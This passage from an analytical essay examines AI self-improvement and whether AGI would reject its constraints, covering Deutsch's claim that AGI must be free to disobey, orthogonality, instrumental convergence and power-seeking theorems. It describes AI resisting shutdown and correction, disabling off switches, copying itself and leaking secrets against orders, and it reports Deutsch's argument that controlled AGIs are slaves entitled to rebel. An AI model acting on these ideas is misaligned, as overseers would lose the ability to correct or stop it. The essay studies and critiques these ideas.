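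Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they help much. Some research finds that most algorithmic progress so far has helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. If AI researchers then raise algorithmic quality to 1,000 while compute stays at 10, capability is still 100. Cunningham and colleagues add that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large models because they kept building large models, in which case researchers short of chips might look for a different kind.

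AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each taking 50 hours on a given set of chips. If AI makes the second almost instant, the total falls from 100 hours to about 50 and stays there until somebody improves the first. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as with making existing code run faster, and less with new model designs, where a proper test takes many.

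Such a spurt could make AI superb at mathematics and programming while improving it much less at messier work. But that AI might also discover a way for models to keep learning after release, and the progress could then quickly spread to everything else.

More capable AI, however, earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This loop is already running inside AI companies and doesn't require AI to do any research. But it also depends on builders, power stations and local politics, and even an AGI would still need people to grant planning permission. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

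### Whether a system can certify its own generality

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) claims to prove mathematically that no system can reliably certify that it is AGI. He concludes that any self-improvement scheme that relies on such a certificate is "ill-posed".

His proof goes roughly like this:

1. Whether a system is AGI depends on what it does across a range of tasks, with given resources, and not on how anybody wrote its code.
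2. Some systems are AGI in this sense and some are not.
3. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science from the 1950s, states that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of this kind.
4. So no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI.
5. A system's own self-test is a program, so it can't do this either.

The weak point is the phrase "for every possible system", because the theorem rules out only a single test that never errs about any system. The theorem leaves open the possibility of a test that is right about one particular system, or about most of the systems a laboratory actually builds. Similarly, no program can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet engineers routinely prove that particular programs will.

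It also isn't obvious that Rice's theorem applies to Majumdar's systems, because the theorem covers programs that may run forever, and his systems have limited time and memory. If the list of tasks is finite, a tester can run such a system on all of them and count its successes. If the list is infinite, the tester can't check every task, but a large enough random sample would still give an estimate as precise as anyone needed.

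Even if the proof were sound, self-improvement wouldn't require a certificate of general intelligence. A laboratory that replaces one model with another doesn't prove that the new one is generally intelligent. It tests both and keeps the better one, and an AI doing research could do the same. Majumdar accepts this, writing that a system "may empirically improve performance on observed tasks". Human scientists can't certify their own general intelligence either, and they have still made progress.

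His paper does point to a weakness in improvement by testing. It shows that a small change in the mix of tasks can turn a system that meets his definition into one that doesn't, as long as there is some task it fails. A successor could beat its predecessor on a thousand tests and be worse at something nobody thought to test. Over twenty generations such losses could add up, particularly in qualities that are hard to test, such as honesty. This gives people who want to keep control of the process a strong reason to test more than raw ability.

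Majumdar's definition of AGI also includes an axiom requiring the system to perform well while violating its safety and policy limits only with some small probability. A system that routinely rejected its constraints would therefore not count as AGI, however clever it was. This is the opposite of the conclusion that AGI must reject its constraints, though here too a definition doesn't determine what machines will do.

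### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of AI research, although most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them. Cunningham and colleagues collect much of this evidence. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because a longer program isn't necessarily a better one.

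Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers on decisions that come up in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. When the task was to make an existing program run faster or score higher, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours. The same models often failed at complicated debugging.

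Cunningham and colleagues also cite two studies of AI's research skills. In *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (2025), Si and colleagues found that AI-generated ideas for AI research got high ratings compared with people's ideas, though high ratings don't show that an idea would work. In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and in carrying the ideas out. Four attempts are too few to establish a failure rate.

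These reports show that AI helps with AI research, but not whether it helps enough to set off an acceleration. In the growth equation, research effort rises in proportion to ability. Cunningham and colleagues try to check how closely that assumption matches reality. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Claude Opus 4.7.

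Judging by past models, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For that gain to double research effort as well, each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15 per cent, which is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration if λ/β is 1.

They estimate the real figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When 3.7 Sonnet came out, nobody had shown clearly that AI made engineers more productive, and one experiment found that it slowed experienced programmers down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15 per cent. At that rate, if λ and β are both 1 and nothing else grows, each doubling of efficiency takes about a third longer than the last.

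The true figure could easily be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. People's work is also only one input to research, so making them four times as productive doesn't make research four times as fast.

But 9 per cent is an average, and the strength of the feedback seems to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, the gain per point would be 19 per cent, above the threshold. Nobody outside the companies can tell how the gain was spread. The calculation is therefore a reasonable argument that no self-sustaining acceleration had happened on average by mid-2026, but it is only weak evidence that none was about to begin.

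Forecasters also disagree. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) whether effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Clark was predicting an ability, and under the growth equation a system could have that ability without causing the acceleration METR asked about.

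### Improvement that people order and improvement that nobody asked for

In all of this evidence, people chose the aim, paid for the chips and decided whether to release the result. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as progress that would speed up without more human labour or computing. People might still be able to stop such an acceleration, and the paper notes that companies or regulators could keep humans in the work even after AI was able to do it alone.

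To change itself without being asked, a system would need skill at AI research, access to its own files, and enough computing power to train and test the new version without anyone noticing the cost. It would also need a reason to do it. One proposed reason is that greater ability helps with almost any goal, which makes self-improvement a natural step towards the system's other goals.

Chalmers doubts that a capable system would always want a successor. He considers a lack of motivation the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion, ahead of diminishing returns. Developers might design AI+ to be uninterested in building AI++, or AI+ might conclude that a more powerful machine with different aims was not in its interests. A system with strong goals of its own might therefore refuse to do AI research that an obedient system without such goals would do on request.

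Supporters of the explosion can answer that a single AI+ would be enough if it greatly valued creating better AI. Chalmers accepts this if that system is the first AI+ built. He thinks other AI+ systems may be able to keep a later one in check.

Self-improvement has dangers even when the AI follows its instructions. Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden gains in ability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. Suppose a laboratory spends three months checking each new model, and the AI systems doing its research begin to produce a better one every three weeks. The managers can slow the research down, check each model for a quarter of the time, or let the AI do the checking. If a competitor is close behind, they may well choose one of the last two, which would weaken their control over the models.

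## The view that AGI must be free to choose its goals and disobey

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that an AI that only does what people ask, even if it designs its own successors on request, could not be AGI. He argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that a mind is general only if it is free to choose its own aims and refuse other people's. If he is right, any AGI would be able to reject its constraints.

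### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations, and he takes his account of how they work from the philosopher Karl Popper. The argument goes like this:

1. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, most of which are wrong at first.
2. Objectives are ideas like any others, so a thinker invents, criticises and replaces them during the search.
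3. A program that can't reach some ideas is cut off from part of the search, so the whole space of ideas must be open to an AGI.
4. The AGI must choose which ideas to consider, by methods, criteria and objectives of its own.
5. Nobody can therefore prove from the program's starting state what it will never think, short of running it.

If nobody can prove what an AGI will never think, nobody can build in a guarantee that it will never think of disobeying.

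A doctor looking for a drug to bring down a patient's fever might realise that the fever is helping to fight an infection, and treat the infection instead. Her first goal was a guess about what would help, and she improved on it. A program that could only search for fever drugs could not have made that change, however well it searched.

Chess programs are Deutsch's main example of AI that is not AGI. A chess position has a finite tree of possible continuations, but it is far too big to search completely. Deutsch writes that every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to branches likely to lead to a win, or failing that a draw. An AGI could learn to win too, but it could also choose not to, switch in mid-game to the most interesting continuation, invent a new game, or refuse to show that it can play at all. If someone threatened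 to punish it, it might comply or rebel.

A chess program plays well because its designers have excluded thoughts like these. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin's summary of a talk Deutsch gave to a Cambridge audience, therefore describes AI as the opposite of AGI and says that progress in one is not progress in the other.

Introductions to computing sometimes call the computer a TOM, a Totally Obedient Moron. Deutsch wants a DATA, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application", which need not disobey often but must be able to. He doubts that anyone could train or test for this. He imagines a school with compulsory disobedience lessons and an end-of-term test, where a pupil who disobeys because the syllabus requires it is still obeying.

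Deutsch's evidence that obedience stifles thought comes from prehistory. Our ancestors' brains were capable of creative thought, yet for hundreds of thousands of years they invented almost nothing. Deutsch argues that their cultures trained children so relentlessly to conform that adults became unable to consider anything new. He offers no direct evidence of how those children grew up. The science writer Matt Ridley stresses population size. Deutsch agrees that it matters but points out that ancient Athens achieved far more than its numbers would suggest.

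The story also weakens his conclusion. These people learned languages and complicated crafts, which he says takes creative guessing, and they obeyed for thousands of centuries. If it happened as he describes, a general mind can be almost completely obedient, but it makes no progress as a result. The lack of progress would matter a great deal to a laboratory that wanted AGI to make discoveries, but it doesn't make obedient AGI impossible.

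Deutsch is most convincing about intermediate objectives. The doctor gave up on lowering the fever, but she never stopped wanting her patient to recover, and she would have made the same discovery even if she had been unable to want anything else. Deutsch doesn't distinguish intermediate objectives from final aims.

Deutsch also assumes too quickly that a mind able to contemplate a goal can adopt it. A crime novelist has to think through a murder in detail, yet she may be incapable of committing one. Deutsch could reply that a mind unable to criticise its final aim can't correct what may be its worst mistake. That is a good reason to want AGI to question its aims, but it doesn't show that an AGI with a fixed aim would fail at any task.

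### Rights and upbringing in place of control

Deutsch writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and that some of them will be criminals, but he doesn't conclude that AGI would be hostile. He compares the fear of rogue AGIs to the old fear that rebellious youths will grow up to reject their culture's values. Most people in an open society obey the law mainly for reasons other than fear of punishment, and he sees no reason why AGIs that grew up in one would be different.

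He therefore recommends treating AGIs much as we should treat children, with full human rights, membership of the culture and an upbringing that leaves them free to think. He regards shackling an AGI's thinking as slavery and thinks a slave is morally entitled to rebel, so trying to control AGIs would help cause the rebellion it was meant to prevent. He doesn't extend this argument to present-day AI, which he doesn't consider a person. Giving Siri humiliating tasks may be weird, he writes, but it doesn't harm Siri.

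People often expect AGIs to be more dangerous than human criminals because they could outthink us and copy themselves. Deutsch answers the first worry with a result from the theory of computation, that any computer with a certain basic set of operations can carry out any computation that another such computer can. He concludes that a human brain can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which he expects technology to equalise.

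Speed and memory are a bigger exception than he allows. If a program planned a fraud in one second, a person with enough paper could follow every step, but the money would be stolen long before she finished. Technology may eventually speed up human thought as much as machine thought, but he gives no reason to expect this by the time the first AGIs are running.

In *The Deutsch Files III*, a podcast interview with Naval (2024), Deutsch says that two copies of an AGI on one computer would each have half the memory and half the processing time, unless somebody bought a second computer. He assumes that the AGI owns the computer it runs on, because "otherwise it's a slave", and so he expects no sudden explosion in numbers. But a laboratory with enough chips for 50,000 computers can run 50,000 copies without asking them. Deutsch's expectation therefore depends on society having already given AGIs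 the property rights he recommends.

### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also argue that general intelligence includes the ability to question one's goals. They start from what they take to be the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, which they summarise as the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals.

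They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People who predict superintelligence mean general intelligence like ours, but more of it. We can reflect on our goals and sometimes revise them, so one would expect a superintelligence to be able to do so too. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goals one already has. An argument that switches between the two meanings isn't valid.

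They illustrate the difference with an adult playing chess against a young child. The adult may realise that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. To do this, she has to think beyond the moves on the board and consider what the game is for. Predictions of catastrophe also require an AI that can think beyond the task it was given.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. People who fear such a system suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that these people don't suppose it could also work out that promises are worth keeping, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

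Müller and Cannon reach a more comforting conclusion than Deutsch. They hold that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI, though they add that a purely instrumental system could still do great damage and that they may have made a mistake. But an AGI that reflects on its goals need not decide in favour of people. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them (perhaps without harming anyone). Even if an AGI changed its goals for the better, its owners would no longer control those goals.

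### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he states that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. For example, a superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

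Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could believe every moral truth and not care about any of them. Bostrom also has an argument that doesn't depend on Hume. He argues that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack a faculty needed for that understanding. This defence is less useful for AGI, because a machine that lacks one of our mental faculties may be unable to do some of our cognitive tasks.

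The mathematician Olle Häggström agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal, since ethical reasoning is one of the things people do. But in his reply to them, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that it would rarely change that goal as a result.

His example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and that evaluates whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard to compare the two goals. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so the standard is still the number of paperclips. Switching to preserving ecosystems would mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

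The same machinery can handle moral arguments. If someone tells a Go-playing machine that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments, it can understand the argument as well as anyone and agree that the claim is true. It can still answer "Yes, but so what", because the argument is irrelevant to winning at Go.

Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to smash the paperclip machine and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offer to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The machine would then change its goal, because doing so results in more paperclips. Bostrom describes milder cases, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

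Häggström also admits that moral philosophy could prove him wrong. This would require that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical that all three hold, and calls the combination a "Tall Order". But he concedes that his reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

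Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do revise their goals. Häggström suggests that people may do this because they are confused about what their final goals are, if they have any, and so try out one after another. That may be true, but it is a convenient explanation because it sets aside humans, the only general intelligences anyone has been able to study.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, apart from some exceptions that make the thesis false if taken literally. For example, an agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function.

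One of his arguments concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose somebody connects an Oracle to an ordinary human-level AI whose goal is to fill the world with paperclips. The AI queries the Oracle about what would happen if it took each of several actions, then picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together, the two systems form a superintelligent agent with the same goal. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must therefore also deny that anyone could build an Oracle.

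Deutsch would probably deny this. To predict what will happen in unfamiliar conditions, an Oracle would need new explanations, and he thinks only a mind with its own objectives can create those. On his view, a real Oracle would be a person and might decline to answer. So the disagreement is over whether a system can create new explanations on request. Armstrong's argument doesn't settle this, because he assumes that the answers are available to whoever asks.

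The orthogonality thesis, even if true, is only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then arguing as though it made hostile AI likely. It would be just as wrong to take comfort from the thesis, because an obedient AGI could be possible without any laboratory managing to build one. Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligence the goal one wants may be hard in practice. An AGI that never questioned its final goal might also resist people who interfered with that goal.

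### A system told never to publish

Suppose a drug company has an AGI study its medicines and tells it never to publish its work. The AGI finds that one of the medicines causes heart failure in people who also take a common painkiller. The company decides to hide this.

On Deutsch's view, the AGI must be able to ask whether the order is right. It might keep the secret, argue with the managers or send a paper to a medical journal, and nobody could have ruled out the paper in advance by inspecting its code. Müller and Cannon would add that an AGI clever enough to see that a data leak would defeat the order could also see that patients are dying because of the order.

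Häggström's kind of AGI might behave quite differently. If asked, it could write a case for publishing that would persuade any ethics committee. It could agree that secrecy will lead to deaths and still keep quiet, because its final goal is to follow the company's instructions and these points are irrelevant to that goal. It would have done all the thinking the situation requires, including the moral reasoning.

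However, an AGI could publish without choosing a new final goal. If its final goal is for patients to be healthy, then keeping the company's secrets was only a means to that end, and it would stop keeping them once secrecy did more harm than good. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to change their subgoals routinely as they learn more. An AGI that was completely free to choose its aims might also keep quiet, for the same reasons a lawyer keeps a client's secrets.

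What the AGI does about the paper therefore wouldn't show who is right. Knowing how intelligent its AGI is also wouldn't help the company much, because the company would need to know what the AGI wants and whether it treats the order as a goal or as a means.

Deutsch does make a testable prediction. He writes that the more a person's creativity "is forced into a monomaniacal channel", the worse that person becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. The company could train one copy of its AGI until it never published anything in any test, leave a second copy without that training, and give both a wide range of new problems, such as how journals should handle urgent safety findings. If Deutsch is right, the restricted copy should do worse, especially where the solution involves rethinking the aim. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could do just as well.

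If it did just as well at everything, Deutsch could still refuse to call it AGI, because he uses the term for a kind of person. But it would be AGI under the definition based on cognitive tasks. That definition would require a system to choose its own final goals only if no system could do all the tasks without that freedom. Deutsch's argument makes it plausible that research that changes what people are looking for requires this freedom, but he hasn't shown it even there.

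### Altman's test and the current systems

On 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Sam Altman asked Deutsch how he would recognise AGI. Altman imagined a future model, GPT-8, that worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century. In the rest of his question, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, the model could also tell the story of how it did it, including "why it decided to work on that", but its output still looked like a language model's. Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes."

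Windows Central objected that solving quantum gravity wouldn't show mastery of a wide range of subjects. That is a good objection if AGI means being able to do any cognitive task, but Deutsch cares more about where the problem came from. He later said that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", and that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*).

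A story is weak evidence by itself, because a language model can write a plausible account of why it chose a problem even when a researcher assigned it. Applying the test properly would require checking the records of what the model was working on and who had asked for it.

Deutsch's answer to Altman is also hard to reconcile with his 2019 essay. There he wrote that, to create AGI, developers would have to drop the technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Developers still use this technique when they train language models to predict text and then reward them for good answers, and these models can do far more kinds of task than any chess program. For example, GPT-6 Astra has come close to human performance at learning unfamiliar games. If GPT-8 came from the same methods and passed Altman's test, Deutsch would have to give up his claim about training.

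One of his claims already looks wrong. He wrote that all the effort that had ever increased AI's capabilities had gone into narrowing its range of potential thoughts. This is a fair description of chess programs, but language models improved largely because developers trained them on an enormous range of text.

His likely answer is that none of this is AGI, because the models only rework what people have already thought. He told Naval that if Mozart were alive, an AI could not synthesise his next great work from his existing ones. He also said that using masses of computing power won't produce AGI, and guessed that his own computer could run an AGI if he knew how to write the program. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a forum post that draws on Deutsch's ideas, describes language models as remixing their training data without originating explanatory theories.

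It's hard to say what would count as more than a remix. Every mathematical proof uses earlier ideas, and Deutsch accepts that creative people combine old ones. He objects only to the claim that creativity is just combination, since nobody could have found the design of a skyscraper in the minds of people banging rocks together. A critic who dismisses an AI's proof as a remix should be able to point to the earlier work that already contained it, because otherwise the same complaint would apply to most human mathematicians.

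Deutsch can better defend his view by pointing out that people chose the problem. A model that answers a question physicists or mathematicians have been asking for decades hasn't shown that it can decide for itself what is worth asking. But if he discounts every success for that reason, no success at an assigned task can count against his view.

Deutsch's argument is easier to test against the task definition. If generality requires the freedom to disobey, no system that reliably does only what people ask will ever do every cognitive task a human can. Current systems don't refute this, because nobody has shown that any of them can do all those tasks. If an obedient system could do them all, Deutsch might still be right that it wasn't a person, but he would be wrong that an obedient machine can't think.

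## The view that resistance comes from pursuing goals

A system that never questions its goal can still have a reason to resist people, because it can't reach the goal if they switch it off. This argument doesn't require the freedom that Deutsch considers essential to AGI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot can have a reason to stay on even if it doesn't value its own existence or object to taking orders, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (repeated in *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

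Suppose the robot's only goal is to get the coffee, and there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If nothing else can go wrong, it has a 95 per cent chance of success with a working off switch. Disabling the switch before leaving makes success certain, so the robot disables it. But if that takes ten minutes, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the café will close in that time, disabling the switch gives the robot only a 90 per cent chance of success, and it does better to leave the switch alone. The off switch matters to this robot only because it affects the chance of getting the coffee.

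The robot also has a reason to resist correction by its owner, such as being reprogrammed to fetch tea, just as Häggström's machine had a reason not to give up paperclips.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro extended this reasoning to advanced AI of any design. He described several "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He expected AI systems to study and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, act like the rational agents of economic theory, protect their goals and themselves, and acquire resources.

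Omohundro's example, in a transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that plays chess. It would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would also want to improve itself, since a better learning algorithm would help it in every future game. Omohundro thought it hopeless to try to prevent self-improvement. If the robot's designers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build another program to do the forbidden computations. So this argument does connect self-improvement with the rejection of constraints, since a limit on self-improvement would be an obstacle to playing better chess.

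However, the drive to protect goals works against the drive to self-improve. A small mistake during self-modification could permanently change the robot's goal, so Omohundro expected such systems to think very carefully before changing themselves.

Bostrom used the name "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns, he points out, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They file because not filing would cause trouble that gets in the way of other things they want. His list overlaps with Omohundro's, and he gives exceptions to each item:

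| Instrumental goal | Whose list | Why it helps | An exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Both | A system can't work towards its goal once it is off | A copy with the same goal could carry on |
| Keeping its final goal | Both | Its future self will then pursue the same goal | Storing a rarely used part of the goal may cost too much |
| Self-improvement | Both | Better decisions make success more likely | Reliable advice may be cheaper |
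| Better technology | Bostrom | It gets more from the same inputs | Developing it may cost more than it gains |
| More resources | Both | Almost any project can use them | Competitors may already hold them |

Bostrom gives the sea squirt larva as an example of self-improvement in reverse. The larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

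Even a modest goal can be unsafe. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, because each check makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. It would stop only if checking had some drawback or it had something better to do.

### What the argument needs besides generality

Omohundro later put each drive into a single sentence. In Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), each one begins "If your goal is to play good chess". The definition of AGI doesn't guarantee that "if". For a system to resist a constraint for Omohundro's reasons, it needs:

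- a goal that lasts long enough for the constraint to get in its way
- the ability to plan
- knowledge of the constraint
- something to gain by removing it, after counting the costs.

AGI would be able to plan, since people plan. It could also work out what an off switch does, though it would have to find out that it had one. The other two conditions don't follow from being able to do every cognitive task. A system that can run a project lasting months must keep track of its aim for months, but the aim could be to work on the project until someone tells it to stop. If so, a stop order wouldn't conflict with the goal.

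Whether a system gains by removing a constraint depends on what else it values. Suppose the coffee robot also places some value on leaving its owner's switch intact. In the simple case, disabling the switch raises the chance of coffee by 5 percentage points. If the robot values an intact switch more than 5% as much as a delivered coffee, it will leave the switch alone.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same point about people. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He separates three claims that writers often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second, which is stronger, is that agents will pursue power. The third and strongest is that they will pursue it so far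 that success would permanently disempower humanity. Evidence for the first claim is not enough to establish the other two.

People who fear AGI can reply that developers may fail to give it the right values. Training has produced some odd goals. One agent, rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Russell imagines a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, giving everybody tumours to test its drugs.

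Thorstad answers that the agents in such experiments were very simple, and that language models understand what people mean much better. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up its cancer research. Its answer was no, and it gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a capable system won't misunderstand the instruction as crudely as Russell's machine does. But the drug company's AGI in the earlier example could have given an equally good moral answer and still kept the deaths secret, so a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act if it had a laboratory.

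### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace this kind of speculation with mathematics. They modelled the world as a finite set of states, such as positions in a maze, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions to get as much reward as possible over time. They asked what optimal policies do for most reward functions, rather than assuming a particular one.

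They defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward available from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer change it. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

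For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. Power in this sense means having options, not necessarily having power over anybody.

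To define "most", they took a reward function and shuffled its rewards among the states in every possible way. For example, a robot might end up permanently off, in a library or in a workshop, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 assigned to the three outcomes in some order. Being off gets the 3 in two of the six possible orders, so if only the long run matters, staying on is best in the other four. With 99 other places to settle instead of two, staying on would be best in 99 per cent of cases.

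Their theorem generalises this pattern. When the agent cannot leave the off state but could settle in other states instead, at least as many shuffles favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it, so the general guarantee is only half. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guarantee to three-quarters for one small example, and suggests that in Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying immediately.

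These results depend on the strong assumptions that the agent behaves optimally, that it can see the complete state of its world, and that every shuffle counts equally. Turner and his co-authors acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can't see everything. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some shuffles much likelier than others. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

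### Counting possible goals

Thorstad objects to the equal counting with an example in which designers replace the single off state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. In the robot's case, if there were 98 dream states plus the library and the workshop, dreaming would be best in 98 per cent of cases.

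If the theorem predicts what real agents would do, developers could solve the shutdown problem by telling agents about Dreamland. But a clever agent would more likely realise that the dream states are all much the same and treat them as one. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do, and the original argument that agents would resist shutdown also depended on that number.

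Thorstad also denies that an agent's rewards could easily have been different. He values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one. Training is meant to make some goals much more likely than others. This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but the theorem still shows that resistance to shutdown needn't come from a survival instinct or a programming error. An engineer who chose a reward function without thinking about shutdown would have no reason to expect the optimal agent to accept being shut down.

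In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks a similar question in a different way and finds a weaker bias. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires sampled at random from all possible desires. He assumes for the sake of argument that Sia has desires and that they are random, though he thinks it fair to doubt both. One reason to doubt that they are random is that if developers train Sia for a task, she is more likely to want to do that task than some random alternative.

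His Sia can care about the whole course of events, including how she reaches an outcome. If she faces a single decision between two options, her random desires are equally likely to favour either. So if her only decision were whether to accept or resist shutdown, we should expect her to resist half the time.

With three or more options, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain outcome is more likely to be Sia's favourite than an act that could lead to any of ten, because averaging over ten outcomes tends to give a middling value. In the same way, a single die roll is more likely to be very high or very low than the average of ten rolls. In an illustration with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, compared with a third each if there were no bias. This bias doesn't clearly favour survival. Gallow notes that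 if Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life.

Gallow finds two more biases. Sia tends to preserve her desires, as Bostrom expected, and in a series of decisions she tends to prefer acts that give her more choices later. The bias towards later choices gives some support to Turner and his colleagues, since being switched off usually ends one's choices. But Gallow doesn't regard it as a bias towards survival or power in the ordinary sense, although such biases may favor the same act in particular decisions. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering people could reduce Sia's options, because she would have fewer agents to interact with. Gallow finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that superintelligence is likely to lead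 to catastrophe.

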